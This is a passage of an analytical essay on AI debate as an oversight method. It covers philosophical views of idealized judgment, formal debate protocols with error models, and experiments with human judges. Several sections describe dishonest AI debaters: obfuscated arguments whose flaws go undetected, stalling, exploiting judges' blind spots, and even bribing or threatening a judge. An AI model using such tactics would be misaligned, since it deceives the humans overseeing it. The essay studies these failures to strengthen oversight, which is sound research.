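The other reply, non-reductionism, is that meaning addition by "plus" is a fact in its own right and can't be reduced to facts about dispositions. Applied to values, this view fits the evidential reading, on which an assisted judgment is good evidence of the correct answer but doesn't make it correct. Ruth's idea of fairness could then require something she would never endorse, however long the debate.

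Kripke's Wittgenstein offers his own solution, in which a community treats Milo as having made a mistake when his answer differs from the one its members agree on. This works reasonably well for the carrying error, but it doesn't help with a mistake that the whole community makes, such as the acceptance of slavery in Hugh's society.

### Wright's test

Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule a person follows. Crispin Wright (2012) distinguishes this doubt from the question "How can I tell what the rule I grasp requires of me here?" Ruth might be sure that she cares about fairness and still wonder what it requires for cyclists.

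One possible answer is that her best judgment settles the matter. In papers from the late 1980s, Wright worked out a test of when best judgment could determine the truth and when it could only track it. The test starts from a statement of this form:

If a person judges under conditions C, then (p is true ↔ the person judges that p).

If C means "whatever it takes to be right", the statement is trivially true, even for the distance to the Moon, which nobody thinks depends on human judgment. Wright therefore required a substantive account of C. He also required that we can know the statement by reflection alone, that we can tell whether C holds without relying on the facts under judgment, and that nothing else better explains why the judgments match the facts.

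Wright compared colour with shape. A good judge of colour has normal eyesight, stands close to the object in daylight and pays attention. We can check all of this without knowing the object's colour, so judgment may help determine what colour things are. To judge shape well, a person needs to look from several sides, which helps only if the object keeps its shape while they do. The conditions for judging shape include a fact about shape, so here judgment only tracks the truth. Wright doubted that moral judgment is like colour judgment in this respect, because a good judge of moral questions would presumably have to be a morally decent person.

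The requirement for a substantive account is a useful way to sort conditions that someone might put into an assistance procedure:

| Condition | Is it substantive? |
|---|---|
| Six exchanges of 200 words each, then an answer within an hour | Yes. Anyone with a clock and a word count can check it. |
| Debate until neither agent expects another statement to change the judge's mind | Yes. It depends on what the agents expect, whether or not the judge is right. |
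| The judge has enough time | Only if "enough" means something like a week, and not "enough to get it right". |
| The agents make no false statements | Yes for accident figures. No for claims about whether a helmet law is fair, since that is the question. |
| The judge is prudent and wise | No, unless someone lists the habits that this requires. |
| The judge is free of bias | No. To call an influence on a value judgment a bias is to say that it shouldn't affect the answer. |

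A fixed debate protocol passes this part of the test, but it can give odd verdicts. Suppose the city adopts a rule of six exchanges, with the argument about liberty first, and declares the result correct by definition. Ruth says no, so the helmet law is wrong. If the clerk who typed the rules had put cost first, the law would have been right, even though the facts about cyclists and hospitals and Ruth's starting opinions would have been the same. Hardly anyone could accept this on reflection, so the protocol fails Wright's requirement that reflection alone can show that judgment matches truth.

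The city could improve the protocol by adding more exchanges, running it in both orders and allowing a night's sleep before the answer. People would propose each change because they thought the earlier version could give a wrong answer. If the city kept adding conditions until nobody could imagine a wrong verdict, it might well end up with "whatever it takes to be right". For some questions, the city may be able to stop sooner. For instance, a short list of plain conditions might be enough to settle whether Dana likes soup.

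A protocol can be useful without defining the truth. A jury's guilty verdict makes a defendant legally guilty, though everyone understands that he may not have committed the crime. A city could likewise treat Ruth's verdict as final for practical purposes while admitting that it might be wrong.

### Why idealize?

David Enoch gave a different objection in his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?" He compares judgment to a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on your watch. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Enoch writes that "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". You would then have no reason to repair the watch, or at least not the usual one.

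Enoch thinks this leaves defenders of idealized judgment with a dilemma. If they define a person's good by actual desires, the theory is naturally motivated but gives absurd results, such as that the doomed marriage is good for the woman who wants it. If they define it by idealized desires, the results are better, but they can't use the usual reason for idealizing, which is that it brings judgment closer to an independent truth. They then seem to have added the idealization to get the answers they already believed.

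Irving and Askell recommend reflection because people have biases, lack knowledge and can't think for long enough. On the evidential reading of debate, these limits make human judgment a less reliable guide to the correct answer. This justification is a problem for the definitional reading, on which a bias is a fault only once the definition of correctness excludes it. The designer therefore can't give the bias as a reason for choosing that definition.

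Enoch considers other reasons to idealize. One is that the results fit our opinions about value. He replies that many theories could be built to fit them, and that a good theory needs something more. Another is that people ordinarily try to imagine an option vividly before deciding whether it would be good for them. Enoch thinks they do this because they already assume, perhaps wrongly, that value is independent of their responses and that vivid imagination helps them detect it.

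Sobel answers that Enoch has overlooked the best reason for idealizing. Suppose you want to find out which flavour of ice cream you like best. You might clean your palate between tastes, make sure you are equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste affects the first spoonful. None of these precautions requires a prior view about which flavour should win, and the tester could run the test blind. They are meant to give you an accurate impression of each flavour, and your liking then determines which is your favourite.

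On Sobel's account, idealized desire works in the same way. There is an independent fact for the procedure to get right, but it is about what an option would be like, not how good the option is. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something else. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. Sobel also doubts that anyone would choose full information to rig the results, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

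He also rejects Enoch's claim that actual desires are the natural starting point. Railton wanted a person's good to be something that wouldn't alienate them, and Enoch thinks this favours what they want now. But visitors to a town happily ask the locals where to eat, and few feel alienated from a desire based on good local advice.

This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it covers only some of the help that debate gives. When an agent tells Greta that the morning swimmers come to the pool for company, she gets a more accurate picture of what closing it would do. Sobel's reason supports that help without assuming the pool should stay open. But Ruth heard the same facts in both orders, and accuracy doesn't favour either order, so a designer who prefers one still has to answer Enoch.

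Enoch's argument doesn't apply to people who propose to revise the ordinary idea of value instead of analysing it, and Sobel points out that many defenders of idealization offered their theories in that spirit. Irving and Askell may belong with them, since they wrote that an alignment scheme is a proposed definition of what it means to be aligned. People who propose a revision don't have to show that everyone has meant this all along, but they do need to explain why their definition is a better target than its rivals. The answer that it removes bias assumes a standard that the definition was supposed to provide. Sobel didn't persuade Enoch, who titled his reply *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

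### Whether one person could know what every option is like

Sobel's defence depends on giving a person an accurate forecast of every option. He had argued in 1994 that this might be impossible. One of his examples is the first kiss. To compare possible first kisses properly, a person would have to know what each would be like as a first kiss, but after experiencing a few, they would no longer be someone who had never kissed anyone.

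Connie Rosati raised a related doubt in 1995. How a life feels depends partly on the personality of the person living it. A timid person and a bold one would experience a year of sailing alone differently, and someone who had both experiences in full might have neither personality. So there may be no single point of view from which a person could appreciate all the lives open to them. Sobel acknowledges that full-information theories are in trouble if nobody can make sense of the perfect forecast, but he still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available.

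Similarly, once Ruth has heard about liberty, she can't come to the argument about cost with a fresh mind. Two copies of Ruth, as in HCH, could each start fresh and hear the arguments in a different order, but someone would then have to reconcile their opposite verdicts.

People may disagree even when each has all the relevant information. Andy Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, asks what a theory like Lewis's should imply if people respond differently to the same thing. As his title suggests, he considers versions in which value is relative. A relativist can accept that helmets should be compulsory relative to Ruth and voluntary relative to her neighbour, but the city still has to pass one law for both of them.

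### Carlsmith on choosing an ideal

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith describes this kind of theory as something like his best guess about ethics, but explains why he doubts that it can provide a single authoritative standard. One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or obvious logical errors, yet reliably turns its readers into egoists. If you are an altruist and learn that it would convert you too, you might think the book brainwashes people or that it shows them a better way to live. After reading it, you would take the second view. More information about the world doesn't seem to settle whether an ideal version of you should read it.

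Carlsmith looks for something that could determine which procedure is right. He can't see what fact about the world would make calm reflection the right choice over reflection in the heat of the moment. A person's present opinions about how to reflect might settle the question, but people have conflicting opinions, and giving these opinions authority over all the others would put them beyond criticism. Letting an idealized version of the person choose starts the same regress as asking Ruth to approve her own procedure.

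Adding more checks doesn't give Carlsmith a natural stopping point either. If the standard is what ten copies of you would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step, he wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. This is a more serious problem for a definition of correctness than for a practical tool like debate, because a judge's limited time is reason enough to end a debate but doesn't justify a cutoff in a definition.

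He accepts that different ways of reflecting might converge, and that much of the guidance from idealized judgment would remain even if they didn't. None of his plausible improved selves wants to spend the world's resources on eating bricks, so he can safely call that a mistake. Where these selves disagree, they could still be worth listening to, because any of them might make a better world by his own standards than he would make without further thought.

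When his possible idealized selves disagree, Carlsmith proposes treating them as advisers he can follow or ignore. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject such a self, since what the friend would become under certain conditions is only another fact about him. On this view, a person has to *choose* an ideal at some point, and that choice helps make them who they are. There is no prior answer for the choice to match, and Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how it can then avoid being arbitrary.

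If he is right, Ruth doesn't have to discover which order of arguments reveals her real opinion about helmets. She can decide which of her two verdicts to stand by, and she seems entitled to, because her own values are at stake. But her neighbour, who would pay the fine for cycling without a helmet, had no part in that decision and could reasonably ask why it should bind him.

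## Formal debate protocols that state how often people may be wrong

On the definitional reading of debate, judges like Ruth are never wrong, because whatever they conclude after the debate is correct. Theorists who want to prove results about debate use the evidential reading instead. They assume that each question has a right answer, state how reliable the judge is, and work out what a debate can then achieve. Debate's error model is easiest to see in this work because proofs must state their assumptions.

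The 2018 theorem about debate assumed a judge who has little time but never errs. Later theorists first allowed for a judge whose answers vary at random, then for one who is consistently wrong about a small share of questions.

### A careful judge with little patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, measure a debate by how far the winning answer is from the truth. In their simplest model, called feature debate, a world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and a question asks for the value of some function f of those features. Two debaters who know the whole world each give an answer, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. Lying doesn't pay, because the judge can check a feature and penalize a false claim. The judge's final belief, f̂, is the average value of f over all the worlds that fit what she has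 seen. If the answers were a₁ and a₂, the first debater's score is

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the other debater gets the negative of this. Each therefore does best by giving the answer that the judge will end up believing.

If f depends on no more than N features, an honest debater can reveal all of them without help, and the judge reaches the correct answer. If f depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 30 of its bolts are sound, and they are. The judge starts by giving each bolt an even chance of being sound, and each debater has ten turns. The honest debater shows the judge ten sound bolts, while the other debater discusses only the paint. The judge then puts the chance that the bridge is safe at 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, although she has reasoned correctly from what she saw.

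Kovařík and Carey found other ways for a debate to fail. For some questions, the judge's belief swings from one extreme to the other with every new feature. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, because the honest debater must use a turn explaining it.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple check: reverse the order of speaking. If the judge's final belief differs by δ between the two orders under optimal play, the debate's worst error is at least δ/2. Ruth's vote on helmets would fail this check badly. She favoured the argument she heard first, whereas in feature debate the last speaker has the advantage, but Kovařík and Carey note that anchoring and framing might favour the first speaker in real debates.

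The order of arguments makes no difference when each is a separate piece of evidence. Each argument then moves the judge's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), up or down by a fixed amount, where p is the probability she gives to a claim. Both debaters use their strongest arguments, and the remaining error is the difference in strength between the evidence each side had no time to present. A short debate can therefore favour a side with three strong points over a side with thirty weak ones, even if the thirty add up to more.

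The judge in this model errs in one recognizably human way, by ignoring the debaters' reasons for choosing the evidence they show her. Kovařík and Carey leave other flaws to future work, but they suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with wrong beliefs about which worlds are likely. This bias would do little harm in a debate long enough to reveal every relevant feature, because those features determine the answer. In a shorter debate she would rely on her starting beliefs for whatever she hasn't seen, and Kovařík and Carey warn that the failures they found in worst-case worlds might then become normal. They also mention debaters who bribe or threaten the judge. A threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it.

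### How few human readings a debate needs

The judge has to read much less if the debaters can make claims about a whole calculation as well as reveal facts. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the number of bits, or single yes-or-no entries, that the judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

The main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the calculation behind her answer. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with s elementary steps, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 readings: log₂ s to identify the step Bob points to, one to read its result, and two to read its inputs. If the answer depends on all n bits of the problem, any debate needs at least log₂ n readings.

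Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a problem with a million bits needs only about 20 readings, which is log₂ of a million. Their upper bound for a calculation with a trillion steps is 43 readings, which is still very few.

However, they assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who reads each bit correctly. They list the effect of asking people about values as an open problem. Because the verdict depends on one step, a judge who reliably gets that kind of step wrong will get the whole question wrong, like the judge who believed 91 was prime.

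### A human oracle with random errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had already allowed the judge's answers to vary. They treat people as a *human oracle*, a black box that answers small questions. In the version that matters here, the oracle answers yes to each question with some fixed probability, so asking again may produce a different answer. The debate is about the result of a written plan, M, which consults the oracle at some of its steps:

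1. Alice carries out the plan. At each step that needs human judgment, she states the probability p̂ that a person would say yes.
2. The debaters jointly produce a random number, which neither can control, and use it with p̂ to settle that step as yes or no.
3. Bob may stop the debate at any step he thinks is wrong.
4. If he does, the judge puts that one question to people many times. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to p̂, and otherwise Bob wins.
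5. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice's final result stands.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Part of the plan is to leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods. Alice leaves out a study and estimates a ¾ probability that a person would see a flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see a flaw.

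This procedure compares Alice's number with what people say about the study. Suppose the study is sound, but three quarters of raters think it is flawed because its design is unfamiliar. Alice then has to say ¾ to win, even if she knows the study is sound. Asking more raters would not correct the mistake.

Random errors can also build up over a long plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a condition on M. Let O and O′ be two human oracles. The plan is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every O′,

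|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of saying yes to any question. A small K means that slightly different people would give the plan nearly the same result.

For example, suppose a plan outputs yes only if 100 separate judgments all come out yes. If the probability of each yes falls from 100% to 99%, the probability that the plan outputs yes falls from 100% to about 37%, so K must be at least 63. If the plan instead followed the majority, the same change would make almost no difference.

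The number of human answers the protocol needs grows with K² and doesn't otherwise depend on the length of the plan. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose their constants to make the proof work, and with K = 1 the published protocol needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result can raise that rate.

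They acknowledge that random variation covers only part of human fallibility. They leave open whether debate could still work if the oracle answered an arbitrary but limited set of questions wrongly, which is closer to systematic error. Removing one debater would not avoid this difficulty. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-AI protocols for the same kind of calculation, which still consults an oracle.

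### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to produce a complete argument that people could check from beginning to end. The 2018 version of debate was meant to avoid this by following one line of argument down to a small question. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious weakness in this method, the obfuscated arguments problem. According to UK AISI, the problem was discovered in OpenAI's experiments with human participants, in which dishonest debaters could win with arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

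Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use a number x, the product of two enormous primes, to explain the problem. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides its possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that x isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Bob can only guess which range to challenge, and Alice then divides that range again. If one of her ten claims is false at each of six levels, Bob will find the flaw by guessing in about one debate in a million.

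The judge in this example never makes a mistake, but on the 2018 account her belief that x is prime is an error, because the right objection would make her drop it. That objection exists, but neither debater can find it, so she keeps the belief.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the debaters' roles. Alice, the "prover", still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the "estimator", only states how probable each one is. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains an amount that depends on the size of his error. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

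Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and doesn't know which it is. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice pursues is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she tries the same trick in the next round, it will be off by at most about 0.01. Alice gains very little because she can't find the flaw either.

The new rules make an honest prover's job harder, since Bob can attack a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ.

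They give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies have found effective. If 40 out of 60 studies favour it, ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If ten of the 40 were wrong at random, each favourable study would have a ¼ chance of being wrong, and the majority would always disappear. So ρ is 4, because 4 × ¼ = 1. In a proof with 60 steps, all of which must be right, one randomly placed error would give each step only a 1/60 chance of being wrong, but the proof would always fail, so ρ is 60.

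Alice will lose when defending a true claim if every argument she can find for it is unstable, so the protocol needs stability to be useful. It doesn't need stability to be safe, because an honest Bob can beat a false claim whether or not Alice's argument is stable, on average and with computing effort comparable to hers. Rejecting some true claims rather than accepting false ones seems sensible when people's judgments are imprecise. But requiring stability would rule out many mathematical proofs, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check separately.

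Brown-Cohen and colleagues report in the July 2026 version of the paper that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim alone. The computation Bob needs for his estimates grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims this factor is already about a billion, so the protocol can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

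UK AISI's research agenda describes the protocol as untested and proposes trying it with human participants. It also proposes testing whether small changes in what people see produce large changes in the result. These experiments could test stability, but the last round would still accept people's answers even when they are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that future protocols should address systematic human error.

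### Letting the critic rewrite one answer in a hundred

Geoffrey Irving, then at UK AISI, proposed a way to address it in May 2025. He writes the human oracle as

H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. A person who gets the same question twice may therefore answer it differently. Irving then states an assumption, G, about how often people are wrong:

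*H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions x drawn from μ.*

Here μ is a probability distribution that sets how often each question comes up. G is a one-line error model that limits how many mistakes people make without identifying any, so it needs no list of biases or theory of why people err.

To make use of G, Irving adds a rule to a debate in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false:

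- Bob chooses a classifier, R, which marks each question 1 or 0.
- If the debate puts a question marked 1 to the human oracle, Bob may replace the answer with any other.
- Bob may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions, so P(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε when x comes from μ.

Suppose Alice's statement is false, but people would accept it because they give wrong answers to certain questions. If G is true, Bob can mark all of those questions and correct the answers. The debate then goes as if people never erred, and Alice loses.

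Bob can also use this power to attack true statements. Irving shows that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement survives errors on any ε-fraction of the questions.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. Alice claims that more than 200 people regularly use the town's swimming pool, and every record she cites supports her claim.

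| Alice's argument | Rewrites needed to defeat it | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf question about one record | 1 | Bob |
| Eleven leaf questions that must all come out her way | 1 | Bob |
| Ten separate records, each enough on its own | 10 | Bob |
| Eleven separate records, each enough on its own | 11 | Alice |
| A majority of 21 records | 11 | Alice |

If Alice's argument rests on a single leaf question, Bob can change the answer, and she loses even though people would have answered it correctly. If she has eleven supports, Bob can remove only ten, and the remaining one is enough. The supports must depend on different leaf questions, however. If the same clerk wrote all eleven records, Bob could defeat them all by changing the answer to whether the clerk was honest.

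A list of Bob's marks for every possible question would be too long to include in a debate. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, named Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff decides whether to reject each question that comes up, then returns to his frozen state so that his decisions stay consistent. The designers can draw sample questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Because both debaters know what Cliff will do, Alice can steer the debate to the eleventh record, and the judge needn't read the other ten.

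Cliff would have to work out a strategy for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard, and Irving wasn't sure how to fix this. It is also less clear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then mark only a set of questions that has an efficient description. That might cover a regular bias, such as misjudging very small probabilities, but not mistakes that follow no pattern.

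### Debate can lead people to the questions they get wrong

The 1% limit means little without a specified μ. Irving considers two distributions, one of the questions people normally receive and one of the leaf questions trained debaters put to them. These could be very different. If people get ten ordinary questions in 1,000 wrong, and the debaters learn to end every debate on one of those ten, people will be wrong every time. The liars in the 2018 digit experiment similarly exploited the judge's weakness for 8s and 9s.

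If the designers apply the limit to ordinary questions, Bob can mark all ten and prevent false statements from winning. But he can then rewrite every human answer in those debates, so true statements can't win either. If the designers apply the limit to the questions that debaters actually ask, they can find out what those questions are by watching the trained debaters, but they have to assume that people answer 99% of them correctly. Those questions may be very strange, and a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence that people will answer them well. Irving warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough for safety.

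Wei Dai raised a related problem in the discussion of Irving's proposal. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. The questions relevant to a debate about one program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can mark every relevant one. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

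Dai wasn't sure how relevant this analogy was, but it does seem to apply to people if, as he assumed, Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the main question. If μ covered a million equally likely questions, Bob could rewrite 10,000 answers, which might include the answers to every useful question about one swimming pool. Somebody therefore has to choose a much narrower μ, which means deciding which questions to group together when counting people's mistakes.

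### Choosing ε without an answer key

Dai also asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many important questions have no known answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replied that spending more can sometimes produce more accurate answers, for example by paying for a team with greater expertise and more time. If the designers also know μ, they can roughly estimate ε by comparing ordinary answers with the team's. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes that come from haste or ignorance, but it treats the team's answers as correct, so the estimate leaves out any mistake the team shares with everyone else. If 3% of ordinary answers are wrong and the team would correct only two thirds of them, the designers will estimate ε as 2%.

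His other suggestion was to set ε by what is competitive instead of what is safe. Developers would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on some kind of work, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving said this "isn't amazing", though he expected developers to face the same choice with many safety settings. The resulting ε would depend on how much caution was possible without stopping progress. If progress stopped at 2%, developers might settle on 1.5%, even if people were wrong 3% of the time. Bob could then not correct every mistake, and a false statement might win.

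G also requires every question to have a right answer. UK AISI's research agenda makes a similar assumption, that the quality of an AI's output is knowable in theory. This is reasonable for a question about attendance at a swimming pool, but doubtful for the question of whether seat belts are a fair comparison with cycle helmets. If the seat belt question has no right answer, there is no true error rate for ε to match.

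Irving's rule would still affect Ruth's vote. Her verdict depends only on whether one case is an exception, so Bob could defeat an argument for compulsory helmets as easily as one against them. The protocol would leave the matter open, which may be the right result, but the city would still need a law.

### Juries and shared mistakes

Another way to reduce human error is to ask several people. The usual justification is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) sets out. If jurors decide independently, and each has the same probability θ > ½ of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the jury grows. With θ = 0.6, the majority of a 101-person jury is right about 98% of the time. If θ is below ½, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong, as happened when Hugh's copies voted on a question that most of them got wrong.

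Designers also have to decide what the jury votes on. Suppose helmets should be compulsory only if they prevent many serious injuries and the state may protect adults from themselves. Three jurors disagree:

| Juror | Do helmets prevent many injuries? | May the state protect adults from themselves? | Should helmets be compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
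| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the jurors vote on the two leaf questions, both pass and helmets become compulsory, but the law fails if they vote on the final question. This is the doctrinal paradox, which legal scholars have discussed since at least the early 1990s. Designers who have a debate collect votes only on leaf questions are therefore taking a side in an old dispute, perhaps without noticing.

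The theorem's requirement of independence is also hard to meet. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, n judges are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones, where c is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Nine judges are worth two when c is about 0.44, and at that correlation adding more judges can't raise the total above 2.3. Human jurors may be more varied than language models, but people who share an education or a culture can also make the same mistakes.

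Some ways of combining votes still work when some judges are badly wrong. *RoPoLL* proves that one corrupted AI judge can distort the result without limit under standard methods of pooling scores. For example, if six judges score an answer at 7 and a seventh enters 7,000, the average is about 1,006, while the median is still 7. Its proposed method tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury.

This kind of guarantee limits how many *judges* are wrong, whereas Irving's assumption limits how many *questions* people get wrong. If nearly every judge makes the same mistake about ten questions in 1,000, a method that relies on most judges being right will fail on those ten. Irving's rule can still protect against the mistake, because ten questions are few enough for Bob to mark.

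A varied jury could make the rule less burdensome by reducing ε. Suppose three judges are each consistently wrong about ten questions in 1,000. If no two of them are wrong about the same question, the majority is always right, and ε falls from 1% to zero. If all three are wrong about the same ten, voting doesn't reduce ε. An experimenter has to test the judges on questions with known answers to find out how much their mistakes overlap.

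## Experiments on factual questions: does assistance correct human judges?

In the standard debate experiment, the experimenter keeps an answer key and gives the judge a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Two debaters each argue for a different answer, and the judge picks an answer. The experimenter then counts how often the judge was right.

That count needs a baseline. Some experimenters use judges who get no help, or ask the same judges what they believed before the debate. Others use consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. A consultant supplies facts and arguments much as a debater does, so if judges do better after debate than after consultancy, the likely reason is that an opponent challenged the debater's claims.

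Scoring judges against an answer key assumes the evidential reading of debate. On the definitional reading, the judge's verdict after a proper debate makes an answer correct, so a key that disagrees with the verdict is wrong. A defender of the definitional reading might say that short debates only approximate an ideal one. Experimenters could check whether short and long debates lead to the same verdicts, but even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the verdict makes the answer correct. These experiments can therefore test only the evidential reading.

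### Debates about short stories

The early studies used QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long texts. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people who knew a text to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who had not read the whole text, then chose between the answers, and the arguments did not help them.

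Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Their judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could look at the passage and at extracts the writers had picked out. Judges who saw only the passage and extracts were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2%. The difference was not statistically significant. Reading the arguments made judges more likely to be confidently wrong, unless the scoring rules gave them a strong reason to abstain when unsure.

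In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story. The debaters, most of them students from New York University's debate team, could read all of it and show the judge short quotations that the software verified as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, and judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

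Michael and colleagues scored each judge with the formula

S = log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says "50%" at the start and goes home scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. By this measure, judges would have done better to give up at once than to question the consultant, because each extra round cost them points and, on average, told them almost nothing.

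Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%) when the language model GPT-4 argued instead of people. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at lying. Judges were right more often when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

Better AI debaters changed this result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a newer version of GPT-4 write 16 candidate arguments at each turn and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who just read the transcript. This is surprising, because a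 single question could have prevented the layperson's mistake in the informal debate on computer science.

The judges in the 2022 follow-up could consult the passage and were already right about three quarters of the time, so the arguments could help them less. In the later studies, judges depended on the debaters for everything they knew about the story. Michael and colleagues report that judges began 91% of the debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The debaters had also changed, so access to the text may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is consistent with debate helping by giving judges facts they don't have.

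The judge must also be able to trust those facts. Khan and colleagues used software that marked genuine quotations, and they expect that without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

### Why the judges went wrong

Both teams read the transcripts behind the wrong verdicts and recorded the causes, so their error models come from observation instead of assumption. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts to which each cause contributed. A verdict could have several causes, and a dash means a cause did not apply or the team did not record it.

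| Cause | Michael: consultancy | Michael: debate | Khan: consultancy | Khan: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge never got the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| The honest side used its evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| The judge overlooked or misread something important | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
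| The judge followed a false intuition | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| The judge misunderstood the question | 4% | 17% | – | – |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% | – | – |
| The right answer required a large inference beyond the text | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

Khan and colleagues had 161 wrong verdicts to study. Michael and colleagues had only about 25 in each column, so a single verdict changes their figures by about four percentage points.

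Judges' errors after consultancy came mostly from missing information, because they had heard only one side of the case and didn't know what to ask for. After debate, the most common cause of error was that the honest debater failed to use a good quotation that was available. On the 2018 account of debate, optimal play would eliminate this kind of error, because the honest debater would make the right objection. Michael and colleagues expect more skilful debaters to make fewer such errors, though they add that dishonest debaters would improve too.

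Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the wrong verdicts after debate, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could respond to her final reasoning. They suggest requiring another round in both cases. This changes the rule for when an answer counts as final, and it corrects an error without any theory of why people stop early.

Inattention and false intuition are the errors that better debaters and stricter rules wouldn't obviously remove. Michael and colleagues blamed intuition far more often than Khan and colleagues did. Perhaps student debaters were better than the AI models of the time at playing to a judge's intuitions, or perhaps the two teams defined the category differently. Both teams could call an intuition false because they had the answer key. The same sense of how characters in a story behave presumably led other judges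 to correct answers. Without the key, a reader of the transcripts could see that a judge had relied on intuition but not whether she should have.

### Scoring the error model that debate implies

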